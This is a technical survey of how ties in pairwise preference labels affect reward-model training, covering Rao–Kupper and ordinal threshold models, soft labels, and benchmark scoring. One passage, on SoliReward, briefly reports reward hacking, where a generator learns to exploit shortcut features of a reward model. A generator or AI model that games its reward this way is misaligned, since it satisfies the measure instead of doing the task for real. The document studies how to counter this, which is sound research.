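Independent errors are a strong assumption when the same language model reads the same two texts twice. At the other extreme, the judge makes the same error in both runs and only the order bias changes. The first answer then wins twice if m + ε is above b, the second wins twice if it is below −b, and otherwise the verdicts conflict. This is the Rao–Kupper model with d = m and a threshold of b. A real judge's errors probably lie between these extremes, so its labels need not follow either model exactly. In both cases, ν depends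 on the judge's order bias, and a high tie rate may be a poor measure of how many pairs of answers are equally good.

Neither model can represent a "both are bad" vote, because the margin does not show how good either answer is. A single ν also implies that the tendency to call ties is the same for every judge and prompt. Tang and colleagues found more draws on easy questions, which fits a constant ν only if answers to easy questions are closer in quality.

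However, a tie option can help separate split opinions from indifference. If half the judges have a margin of +4 and half have a margin of −4, and all follow the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, about 48% vote for each answer and 5% call a tie. Indifferent judges would give 25% to each answer and 50% to the tie. A model with one margin per pair and a shared ν still estimates a margin of zero in both cases, but a developer can distinguish them by looking at the votes if each pair has several.

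## What a reward model learns when ties are modelled, forced or dropped

Someone training a reward model can give ties their own probability, make the judge pick a winner, or discard the ties. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu and colleagues compared the first two. To model ties, they minimize the negative logarithm of the Rao–Kupper probability of each pair's recorded label, whether a win or a tie. Their main theoretical result is that if judges follow the Rao–Kupper model and settle ties by coin flip, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model learns margins that are too small.

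### Why coin flips shrink the margin

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit it. The proof has three steps.

First, work out what the forced labels look like. If judges flip a fair coin whenever they would have called a tie, half the ties become wins for the first answer, and the chance that the label names it as the winner is

q = P(win) + P(tie)/2.

The second step is to find what the Bradley–Terry model learns from such labels. If it gives the first answer a win probability p, the average log-likelihood of a label is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only when p = q. The fitted margin d̂ therefore satisfies σ(d̂) = q.

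Third, insert the Rao–Kupper probabilities. The three outcomes add up to one, so q is also (1 + P(win) − P(loss))/2. The odds q/(1 − q) equal exp(d̂). With a for exp(d) as before, P(win) is a/(a + ν) and P(loss) is 1/(1 + νa), and the odds simplify to

exp(d̂) = a · (1 + ν² + 2νa) / (2ν + (1 + ν²)a).

Taking logarithms gives

d̂ = d − log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)a) / (1 + ν² + 2νa)].

1 + ν² is larger than 2ν for any ν above 1. The fraction in square brackets is therefore above 1 whenever the first answer is better, and the learned margin is smaller than the true one. As the true margin grows, the fraction approaches (1 + ν²)/(2ν), so the learned margin is never more than log((1 + ν²)/(2ν)) below the true one. This limit is 0.51 at ν = 3 and 0.96 at ν = 5.

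The learned margin always has the right sign, so the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly. Smaller margins shrink proportionally more. At ν = 3, a margin close to zero shrinks by a quarter and a margin of 4 by an eighth.

The theorem treats each pair separately, so the learned margins it gives can be slightly inconsistent when a prompt has more than two answers. Suppose A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2. At ν = 3, the formula gives learned margins of 1.61 for each of those pairs and 3.51 for A over C. But the first two margins add up to about 3.23, so no set of rewards satisfies all three, and the reward model can only fit them approximately. This matters little for data with one pair per prompt.

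### One pair under three treatments

The formulas also show what happens when a developer drops ties, a case the theorem does not cover. The figures in this example are calculated from the formulas, not taken from a published experiment.

If a pair has a true margin of 2 and judges follow the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3, they call a win 71.1% of the time, a tie 24.6% and a loss 4.3%.

- A reward model trained with the Rao–Kupper loss at ν = 3 fits all three percentages at a margin of 2.00, the true value.
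- With forced choices, the first answer wins 71.1% + 12.3% = 83.4% of the time, and the log-odds of that give a margin of 1.61.
- With ties dropped, only the wins and losses remain. Their ratio is 16.5 to 1, which gives a margin of 2.80.

If the judges follow Davidson's model with ν = 1, the first answer wins 53.4% of comparisons, ties 39.3% and loses 7.2%. Forcing a choice gives the first answer 73.1% of the labels and a margin of 1.00. Dropping the ties gives a margin of exactly 2.00, because the odds of a win against a loss in Davidson's model are exp(d) however many ties there are.

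| True margin | Rao–Kupper judges, forced | Rao–Kupper judges, dropped | Davidson judges, forced | Davidson judges, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

If judges follow the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties biases the reward because the model's threshold makes the remaining verdicts more lopsided. If they follow the Davidson model, dropping ties doesn't bias the reward and only wastes the 39% of labels that are ties.

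Forced choices shrink the margin under both models, but the limit in the theorem applies only to Rao–Kupper judges. With Davidson judges at ν = 1, coin flips halve every margin, so the amount lost grows with the margin. This error is easier to fix than the Rao–Kupper errors, because the ideal policy depends on the reward divided by β, and a developer who also halves β recovers the original policy. The Rao–Kupper errors change small and large margins by different proportions, so no single β corrects them all.

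Errors of this size can greatly affect the trained policy. At β = 0.5 and a margin of 2, the ideal policy raises the first answer's probability relative to the second's by a factor of exp(4), about 55. The forced-choice margin of 1.61 gives a factor of 25, and the dropped-tie margin of 2.80 gives about 270.

Modelling ties recovers the true margin only if ν is right. If the judges have ν = 3 but the developer trains with the Rao–Kupper loss at ν = 5, the fitted margin for the same pair is 2.47. At ν = 1.5 it is 1.45, which is further from the true margin than the forced-choice result. This matters in practice because developers who use this loss for reward models tend to fix ν in advance.

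### Whether forced choices are random

The shrinkage depends on the assumption that judges choose at random when they see a tie. But a Rao–Kupper judge sees a tie whenever the perceived difference is below the threshold, and that difference is rarely exactly zero. If the judge picks the answer that seemed slightly better when forced to choose, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns the true margin.

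Forcing Rao–Kupper judges to choose could therefore cause anything from no shrinkage to the full amount in the theorem. In the example with d = 2 and ν = 3, judges who follow their lean would pick the better answer in 69% of their ties, compared with 50% for judges who flip a coin.

Liu and colleagues assume, but do not test, that forced choices between tied answers are coin flips. Some evidence suggests that judges do better than chance on close pairs. The *HelpSteer2-Preference* annotators, for example, often preferred one of two answers with equal scores. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that annotators could see slight differences between two generated videos with identical scores. But two answers can get the same score on a five-point scale without anyone thinking they are equal, so neither result shows what judges do with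 pairs they would call ties.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *SoliReward*, arguing that comparing videos of similar quality forces annotators into subjective tie-breaking, which adds noise. Five annotators agreed 54.7% of the time when they compared pairs of videos, and 77.3% when they marked single videos as pass or fail. The pairwise task had a Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.35. Together with the 54.7%, this implies that chance alone would produce 30% agreement, which is possible only with at least four answer options. The pairwise choices were therefore probably further from random than they would be if annotators had only two options, where coin flips would produce 50% agreement. The 54.7% also covers all the pairs they compared, including those with an obvious winner, rather than only videos of similar quality.

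A simple, direct test would be to have judges label pairs with a tie option, then ask which answer they would pick if they had to choose. If two judges who both called a tie agree on the forced choice more than half the time, their choices are not random.

Even when undecided judges agree with each other, their choices might not reflect quality, since they may all tend to pick the longer answer. A habit of picking the first answer is less harmful, because the developer can shuffle the order, which makes those choices effectively random.

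### Correcting data without tie labels

Most preference data sets have no tie option, so developers using them cannot switch to a loss with ties. Liu and colleagues propose a correction for these data sets that recovers the true margin d from the learned margin d̂ by solving the equation for d. The solution is unique because d̂ always increases with d.

The algorithm makes this correction at each training step. It treats the reward model's current margin as the shrunken margin d̂ and solves for the d that would have shrunk to it. It then computes the bias, d̂ − d, which is negative when the margin is positive, subtracts it from the current margin, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry loss.

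Liu and colleagues describe this as a variant of the adaptive margin that Meta used to train Llama 2's reward model. An adaptive margin subtracts a positive number from the reward margin inside the loss, so the model must separate the two answers further before the loss becomes small. In Llama 2 that number depended on how strongly annotators preferred the winner, but here it depends on the model's own reward margin. Offset DPO applies the same idea to implicit rewards.

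But the algorithm appears to have the wrong sign. Subtracting a negative bias enlarges the margin before it enters the loss, so the model can fit the labels with a smaller margin of its own. In the example, the forced labels correspond to a margin of 1.61. Training would stop when the enlarged margin reached 1.61, at which point the model's own margin would be 1.28. The forced labels had already reduced the margin, and subtracting the bias would reduce it further.

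Adding the bias fixes this. The loss should treat the model's margin as the true one, shrink it with the theorem's formula, and compare the result with the labels. A margin of 2.00 then becomes 1.61, which matches the labels. This version needs no equation solving, and it is the one that resembles an adaptive margin, since it requires a wider gap between the answers. Another option is to train an ordinary reward model and undo the shrinkage afterwards.

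The paper subtracts the bias in both its explanation and its algorithm. If the code did the same, the experiments tested a method that reduces margins further.

### The experiments with simulated and machine-labelled ties

Liu and colleagues ran four experiments. In the first, they generated a random true reward for short sequences of digits and simulated Rao–Kupper judges. In the forced-choice version, the judges picked a winner at random whenever they would have declared a tie. Liu and colleagues then trained the same neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss and with the tie loss, and compared the learned margins with the true ones. The tie loss reduced the error by 0.021 at ν = 2, 0.024 at ν = 5 and 0.035 at ν = 10. The theorem limits the shrinkage at these values to 0.22, 0.96 and 1.62, so each improvement was less than a tenth of the limit, even though the simulated judges followed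 the Rao–Kupper model exactly.

In the other three experiments, Liu and colleagues used DPO on the forced-choice HH-RLHF data, with β = 0.1.

They first applied the correction to Pythia-160M, a very small open language model, and measured how often its implicit reward matched the human choice on test pairs. Setting ν = 1 turns the correction off and gives ordinary DPO.

| ν in the correction | Test accuracy |
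|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% |

Seven points is a large improvement for such a small change, but the theorem does not explain it. Accuracy depends only on the margin's sign, and coin flips do not change the sign of a well-fitted margin. The gain would have to come from how the change affects a small model's training in one pass over the data.

The best setting's advantage over ordinary DPO may also be partly chance. To the four decimal places reported, all four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests that the test set had 240 pairs. If so, the best setting got 17 more pairs right than ordinary DPO. That difference is about one and a half standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent.

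They then trained Pythia-2.8B both with ordinary DPO and with the correction at ν = 5, the best value from the smaller model. Two larger language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, judged which answer was more helpful. Excluding ties and refusals, the corrected model won 55.8% of comparisons according to Llama and 53.7% according to Qwen. Whether such small leads could be due to chance again depends on the size of the test set, and the paper gives no error bars.

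The last experiment is the only one that trained a language model on tie labels. Llama and Qwen each answered yes or no to whether the two responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 (about 0.5%) as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2.2%). Liu and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B on mixtures with different shares of tied pairs, using either ordinary DPO with the original human choices or DPO with the Rao–Kupper loss at ν = 5. Qwen judged the results when Llama had labelled the ties, and vice versa.

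The tie loss did better against DPO as the share of ties in the training data rose, and it won well over half the comparisons when the data contained only ties. When Llama labelled the data and Qwen was the judge, the tie loss was ahead whenever ties made up more than 20% of the data. It did slightly worse when Qwen labelled the data and Llama was the judge, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be because Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties.

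The ties-only result is weaker evidence than it seems. DPO training starts with every margin at zero, where a tie is already most probable, so the tie loss has no gradient at the start and a model trained only on ties should barely change. The comparison mostly shows that the original model gave better answers than a copy that DPO had trained on a few hundred or a few thousand doubtful preferences. That supports leaving forced ties out of DPO, but it does not show that the model learned anything useful from the tie labels. The mixed data sets are a fairer test, though they lack a comparison with DPO on the clear pairs alone.

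The value ν = 5, which implies that equally good answers tie two thirds of the time, also fits these labels badly. Liu and colleagues cite earlier reward models trained on HH-RLHF, which gave 83.6% of the pairs average margins between −0.6 and 2.94. Undoing the theorem's shrinkage at ν = 5 raises the upper end of that range to about 3.85, where the Rao–Kupper model predicts that 9% of labels are ties. Smaller margins produce more ties, so at least 7% of the whole data set should be ties, well above the 0.5% and 2.2% that the two language models labelled as ties.

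Liu and colleagues name the lack of human-labelled ties as the main limitation of their work, and say such data is scarce and expensive to collect.

### Reward models trained on human ties

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* provides part of this missing test, for video instead of text. The researchers hired professional annotators to compare 182,000 pairs of generated videos. For each pair, the annotators chose a winner or a tie on visual quality, motion quality and how well the video matched the prompt. The researchers then trained two versions of their reward model, VideoReward, from a 2-billion-parameter model under identical settings, one with the Bradley–Terry loss and one with the Rao–Kupper loss at ν = 5.

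On held-out pairs, the Bradley–Terry version gave many human ties sizeable margins, much like those of clear pairs. The Rao–Kupper version grouped the ties near zero and kept wide margins for clear wins and losses. This is good evidence that a reward model can use human ties to learn which differences do not matter. It does not show that the Rao–Kupper formula is necessary. Coin-flip labels would also have pulled the ties' margins towards zero, and the comparison did not include a version trained on the same ties with those labels.

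The paper's formula for a win by the first video contains a misprint. It multiplies the wrong reward term by ν, which would cap that probability at 1/ν, or 20% at ν = 5. The formulas for a tie and for a win by the second video are correct. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which also trains a reward model for video, uses the same loss, also with ν = 5.

Lian and colleagues construct ties from labels on individual videos. Annotators mark each video as pass or fail on a single criterion, such as whether the motion is physically plausible. Two passing videos form a tied pair, and a passing and a failing video form a clear pair. The reward model is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, using a label of one half for each tie, which has the same effect on average as choosing the winner by coin flip.

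*SoliReward* adds ties to counter reward hacking, where a generator learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. A reward model trained only on clear pairs learns to score passing videos above failing ones, but it can still give a few passing videos much higher scores because of a shortcut feature. A generator trained against it will then learn to exploit that feature. Training on tied pairs penalises these gaps, and the scores of passing videos became more concentrated in the *SoliReward* experiments.

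Lian and colleagues do not pair failing videos as ties, because one failure may be worse than another. The VideoReward data does include ties between bad videos, as well as between good ones.

### How benchmarks test reward models on ties

Most tests of reward models use only pairs in which one answer is clearly better, and count how often the model scores that answer higher. *IsoVRBench* (2026), a benchmark for video reward models, notes that published benchmarks usually also ignore pairs on which the reward model has no preference. Leaving these pairs out can change the rankings considerably. The model VisionReward, which had no preference on 21% of the pairs, ranks seventh if those count as errors but second if they are left out.

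The main test of whether a reward model treats equally good answers equally is Ties, one of six domains in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Ties contains 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, each with many correct answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones.

The score for this subset combines two tests: whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores the seven colours between 4.2 and 5.0. If the best wrong answer scores 3.0, the model passes both tests, because the gap of 1.2 is wider than the spread of 0.8. If the best wrong answer scores 3.8, the ranking is still right but the gap is only 0.4, so the model fails the second test.

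Malik and colleagues chose this rule with reinforcement learning in mind. A policy trained against the reward model should gain more reward from replacing a wrong answer with a correct one than from switching between correct answers. Otherwise, it may end up always giving the same correct answer.

The Ties subset's scoring rule compares gaps within one model's scores, so multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the result. If forced choices halved every margin, the model would get the same result as it would with the true margins. The subset therefore measures arbitrary preferences among good answers, and it cannot detect most of the bias described by the theorem.

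The table shows some of the results that Malik and colleagues published in June 2025. The judges are language models that rate or compare answers in text, while the other models output a reward directly.

| Model | Type | Ties | Average over six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | Judge | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct RM-RB2 | Reward model | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 83.7 | 76.5 |
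| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 4B) | Reward model | 67.4 | 75.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Judge | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The model with the best average ranks only in the middle on Ties, so ranking clear pairs well does not guarantee even treatment of equal answers. With 102 prompts, a few items can move a score by several points, so small differences mean little. Judges' scores are also hard to compare with those of the other models. Malik and colleagues found that judges asked to rate each answer from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. This lowers their scores on most of the benchmark, but the second test in the Ties subset rewards identical ratings for correct answers.

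The second row is more relevant to tie-aware training. Malik and colleagues trained that model themselves with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on clear pairs, and it still scored 88.3. Scores for their smaller models varied widely with the starting model and the data. With the same two data sets combined, the best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6 on Ties, while the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 60.6. With only one of the data sets, the Qwen model scored 62.4 or 56.0, depending on which one was used.

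Training settings also affected the Ties score. For one combination of model and data, raising the number of passes from one to three improved the score from 51.7 to 58.2 at a moderate learning rate, but lowered it from 40.3 to 31.1 at a higher one. A developer would have to control for all of these factors to show that tie labels improve the score.

It is also uncertain how much a high Ties score helps in practice. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 sampled answers on tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and factual knowledge. The average *RewardBench 2* score predicted the results well (correlation 0.87). The Ties score predicted them less well, but Malik and colleagues point out that none of these tests measures the skill Ties was built to capture. A test with one correct answer per question cannot show whether a policy still gives varied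 answers.

Newer scores for the subset are harder to find. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page records results for 188 models and lists the overall benchmark as not yet saturated. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests language-model judges on the benchmark, leaves out the 102 Ties prompts because its evaluation format requires one correct answer and three wrong ones.

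## Ties as one grade on an ordinal scale

On many annotation forms, annotators rate how much better one answer is than another. If the options are "much better", "slightly better", "about the same", "slightly worse" and "much worse", a tie is the middle grade of an ordered scale. Developers often discard most of this detail, as Meta did when it trained Llama 3.

One way to train a reward model on the grades is to use a threshold model, which divides the range of possible margins into one interval per grade. The other is to turn each grade into a target win probability and keep the Bradley–Terry loss.

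### Cut points on the margin

The threshold model starts from the Rao–Kupper judge, who perceives the margin d with a logistic error ε. Cut points divide the line into grades, and the judge reports the grade whose interval contains d + ε. For a grade between a lower cut a and an upper cut b,

P(grade) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d).

The top grade has no upper cut, so its first term is 1. The bottom grade has no lower cut, so its second term is 0. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) gives the general version, which dates from McCullagh's 1980 work and allows other error distributions, such as the normal.

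With three grades and cuts at −α and α, the top grade has probability 1 − σ(α − d) = σ(d − α), which is the Rao–Kupper probability of a win. The bottom and middle grades likewise have the Rao–Kupper probabilities of a loss and a tie.

In a five-grade example, the cuts are at −3, −1.10, 1.10 and 3. The inner cuts are plus and minus log 3, as in the Rao–Kupper model with ν = 3. At a margin of 2, the probability of "much better" is 1 − σ(3 − 2), or 0.27. The probability of "slightly better" is σ(3 − 2) − σ(1.10 − 2), or 0.44.

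| Margin d | Much better | Slightly better | Tie | Slightly worse | Much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The tie column is the same as in the three-grade model, because the outer cuts only split the wins and the losses.

To see what each label does in training, take the logarithm of the formula. For a grade with two cuts, a little algebra gives

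log P(grade) = log σ(d − a) + log σ(b − d) + constant,

where the constant depends only on the cuts. The label therefore acts like two ordinary comparisons, one pushing the margin above a and the other pushing it below b. They balance at the midpoint. A tie pulls the margin towards 0, and "slightly better" pulls it towards 2.05, from above as well as from below. An ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would keep widening the margin on the same pair.

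"Much better" has only a lower cut, so its loss is −log σ(d − 3), which keeps falling as d increases. This is the Llama 2 loss with its adaptive margin set to 3.

### Learning the cuts

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with this loss and learned the cuts together with the rewards. This let them learn the width of the tie interval from the data instead of fixing ν in advance.

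When the cuts are learned, the rewards and cuts can grow without limit. Suppose the model is flexible enough to place every training margin inside the right interval. Doubling all the rewards and cuts then keeps every margin in its interval but moves it further from the edges, which lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the loss has no finite minimum in this case, and the rewards and cuts kept growing in a run without a safeguard. They therefore add a penalty on the squared cuts.

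The paper also proves that if swapping the two answers always mirrors the grades, the cuts must be symmetric around zero. Imposing this symmetry halves the number of cuts to learn. The symmetric version beat the unrestricted one in 10 of 12 comparisons.

### A target probability for each grade

Soft labels avoid cuts altogether. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu and colleagues convert each grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and train with

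loss = −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d).

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. It equals the Bradley–Terry loss for a win when z = 1 and for a defeat when z = 0. For z between 0 and 1, the loss is smallest where σ(d) = z. A tie, with z = 0.5, therefore has a target margin of 0, and a "slightly better" label with z = 0.75 has a target margin of 1.10.

The justification rests on one assumption, which Liu and colleagues call the wisdom of the crowd. If Z is the number that a randomly chosen annotator's label converts to, then for every prompt x and every pair of answers,

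E[Z | x, y₁, y₂] = P(y₁ beats y₂ | x).

The right-hand side is the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer. Individual annotators' labels may be far from that share, but their average must equal it, whichever scale the annotators use. The name refers to Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

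Counting a tie as half a win does not determine how often ties occur. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, annotators with a tie option could call a win 60% of the time and a tie 40% of the time, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. They could also call a win 80% of the time, a loss 20% of the time and never a tie. A threshold model, by contrast, predicts a specific tie rate for each margin.

Judges who follow a threshold model generally violate the assumption. Scoring a tie as 0.5 shrinks the learned margin just as breaking ties by coin flip does, and adding more grades can shrink it further. At a true margin of 2, the five grades in the table, with values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, give an average label of 0.73 instead of the 0.88 that the assumption requires. A reward model trained on those soft labels would learn a margin of about 1.0 when the true margin is 2, and about 2.4 when it is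 4. The learned margin depends on the annotation form as well as on the answers.

### Why finer labels should reduce overfitting

Liu and colleagues also argue that grades help a reward model generalise from limited data. Their argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match pure noise. Assign each of n training pairs a random sign ε of +1 or −1. Then find the model h in the class whose losses ℓ line up best with those signs, and average the result over the random signs and data sets:

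complexity = (1/n) · E[ max over h of Σ εᵢ · ℓ(Zᵢ, h) ].

If the complexity is high, the model may have reached a low training loss just by fitting noise. Under a standard bound, with high probability, the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most twice the complexity plus a term that shrinks as n grows.

The proof that grades lower this number starts from the fact that cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the average loss over several possible labels equals the loss at their average. With unlimited data, any scale that satisfies the assumption therefore leads to the same reward model.

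Second, a weighted coin can turn a graded label into a binary one. A label of 0.75 becomes a win with probability 0.75 and a loss otherwise. The average stays the same, so the binary label is the graded label with extra noise.

For any fixed set of signs, each model's total is a straight-line function of the labels, and the maximum of such functions is convex, or bowl-shaped. By Jensen's inequality, that noise in the labels can raise the maximum's average but cannot lower it. Binary labels therefore have at least as high a complexity as graded ones.

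The theorem does not establish how large the benefit is. It also compares a tie label with a noisy winner label on the same pair, so it does not cover the more common practice of dropping the pair. *When Less Is More* (2025) reports that binary feedback can recover a ranking better than ordinal comparisons can, in a model whose grades exclude ties. Both results can be right because the theorem assumes that grades average to the correct probability.

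### Experiments with simulated grades

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a public collection of about 77,000 preference pairs. The pairs had no grades, so the researchers used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to grade them. They divided the model's margins by 20/3 to make the win probabilities less extreme, then either used those probabilities as labels or sampled labels from them on two-, three- or five-grade scales. The five-grade scale had values of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B five times each on every kind of label.

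The table gives average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection and on RewardBench (the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*), whose data comes from other sources.

| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five grades | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three grades | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
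| Two grades | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

The differences on held-out data are no larger than the usual variation between runs. On RewardBench, most of the gain from grading came from adding a tie grade, which improved accuracy by about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three grades to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma.

The simulation favours ties, though. Suppose the 27-billion-parameter model gives the better answer a probability of 0.65, which is typical after the rescaling. A two-grade label is wrong 35% of the time. The three-grade procedure produces a tie 70% of the time and the right winner the other 30%, so it never produces the wrong winner. Real judges who can choose a tie still make some mistakes. The gain also depended on the loss. When Liu and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with a hinge loss, which stops widening a margin once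 it reaches a set size, the tie grade added only 0.4 points on RewardBench, well within the variation between runs.

A second experiment varied the share of ties in a training set of 32,768 pairs.

| Share of ties | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
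| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Training only on ties fails because a model that gives every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly. Liu and colleagues conclude that a certain share of ties improves learning. Held-out accuracy rose by one or two points in most mixtures, but RewardBench accuracy rose in some and fell in others.

More surprisingly, accuracy at 75% ties, with only 8,192 clear pairs left, was about the same as with four times as many. Either the model learned something from the ties or 8,192 clear pairs were already enough. Training on those clear pairs alone would settle this. Liu and colleagues expect that it would do worse, but they do not report that run.

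Ties had a much clearer effect on confidence. The measure was the cross-entropy between each model's win probabilities and those of the 27-billion-parameter model, where lower is better and giving every pair even odds scores 0.69. Trained without ties, Llama scored 1.04 and Gemma 6.48, both worse than even odds. With 25% ties, the scores fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Models trained only on clear pairs had learned extreme margins for pairs that should have had moderate ones.

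### What "slightly better" means

The main objection to soft labels is that "slightly better" describes the size of a difference, while the target describes the share of people who would agree with the preference. If two recipes are identical except that one misspells "oregano", nearly everyone would prefer the correct version, but only slightly. Giving that "slightly better" label a target of 0.75 implies that a quarter of readers would prefer the misspelling.

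The assumption works better when opinion is evenly split, as on the necklace question from MultiPref, because opposite labels average to 0.5, the true share.

Threshold models have a milder version of the same problem, because one margin has to represent both how strong a preference is and how consistently judges express it. In the five-grade example, no margin gives "slightly better" more than 44% of the labels. If every judge chose that grade, the model could reproduce those labels only by moving the outer cuts much further out.

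The probability to assign to "slightly better" is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues use 75% in their proposed guideline, 80% in their experiments and 70% as an example in their conclusion. The corresponding target margins are 1.10, 1.39 and 0.85.

They suggest solving this by instructing annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population think the first answer is better, and "slightly worse" means 25% do. This would give the grades a common meaning, but annotators would have to forecast other people's opinions instead of reporting their own, and the paper does not test whether they can. Averaging would not remove a mistake they all share, such as overestimating how many people like long answers.

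Annotators also differ in how they use a scale, and a threshold model can allow for some of this. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), which compares answers by language models and human therapists, uses a nine-grade threshold model with a separate shift for each participant. The shift captures a participant's general lean towards one kind of answer, but capturing a reluctance to use the extreme grades would require each participant to have their own spacing between thresholds.

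These doubts matter much less for ties than for the grades on either side. If swapping the answers turns every "slightly better" into "slightly worse" and leaves a tie unchanged, 0.5 is the only target for a tie that treats both answers alike. Both approaches train the margin of a tied pair toward zero.

Liu and colleagues object to the Rao–Kupper model because it adds a parameter that someone must tune, and five grades would need several more. They also argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people call a tie. But the values assigned to intermediate grades are tuning choices too, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* shows that a model can learn the thresholds between grades from the data.

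### Learned cuts against soft labels

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the two approaches on real annotations from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, graded from −3 to 3. They also tested two other ways of using grades, Llama 2's fixed margins and a scaled loss that gives strong preferences more weight. The table shows average RewardBench scores for three starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

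| Training data and model | Soft labels | Fixed margins | Scaled loss | Learned symmetric cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 72.2 | 80.2 | 75.7 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 69.4 | 74.9 | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 | 76.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 69.9 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.0 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 76.4 |

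Learned cuts beat soft labels in five of the six rows here and in all six on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. They beat the best of the other three methods in only three rows here and four on RM-Bench.

All the models used the same random seed, so the results do not show how much scores vary between runs. A test with corrupted labels suggests they vary considerably. When the researchers moved 75% of the HelpSteer2 grades up or down by one, the Llama score fell from 84.3 to 80.8, but when they moved all of them, it rose to 84.6. The extra errors are unlikely to have helped, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance. Learned cuts led soft labels by an average of 4.7 points.

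The learned cuts also helped predict the grades. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models that had cuts added after training did worse, predicting the exact grade at most 16.1% of the time. That comparison is weaker than it looks because about 22% of HelpSteer2-Preference pairs had an average grade of zero. If the test pairs were similar, always guessing "tie" would have predicted the exact grade more often than any of the recalibrated models.

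Afsharrad and colleagues report that learned cuts also made mistakes smaller. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 RewardBench pairs by an average margin of 3.83, while the model with learned cuts misranked 282 by an average of 0.50. The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but part of the drop in their size may be a change of scale, because rewards have no common unit across models and the penalty on the cuts keeps the second model's rewards small.

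None of these results isolates the contribution of ties. The zero grades in HelpSteer2 are averages of forced choices, and the comparison does not include a version trained without those grades. The paper also gives a DPO version of its loss but leaves testing it to future work.

### Grading answers instead of pairs

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) puts the ordinal scale on each answer. A language model reads the prompt and one answer, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 as the next token become a distribution over nine ratings. Training on a clear pair maximises the probability that the preferred answer receives the higher rating:

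P(y₁ beats y₂) = Σₛ p₁(s) · [p₂(1) + … + p₂(s − 1)],

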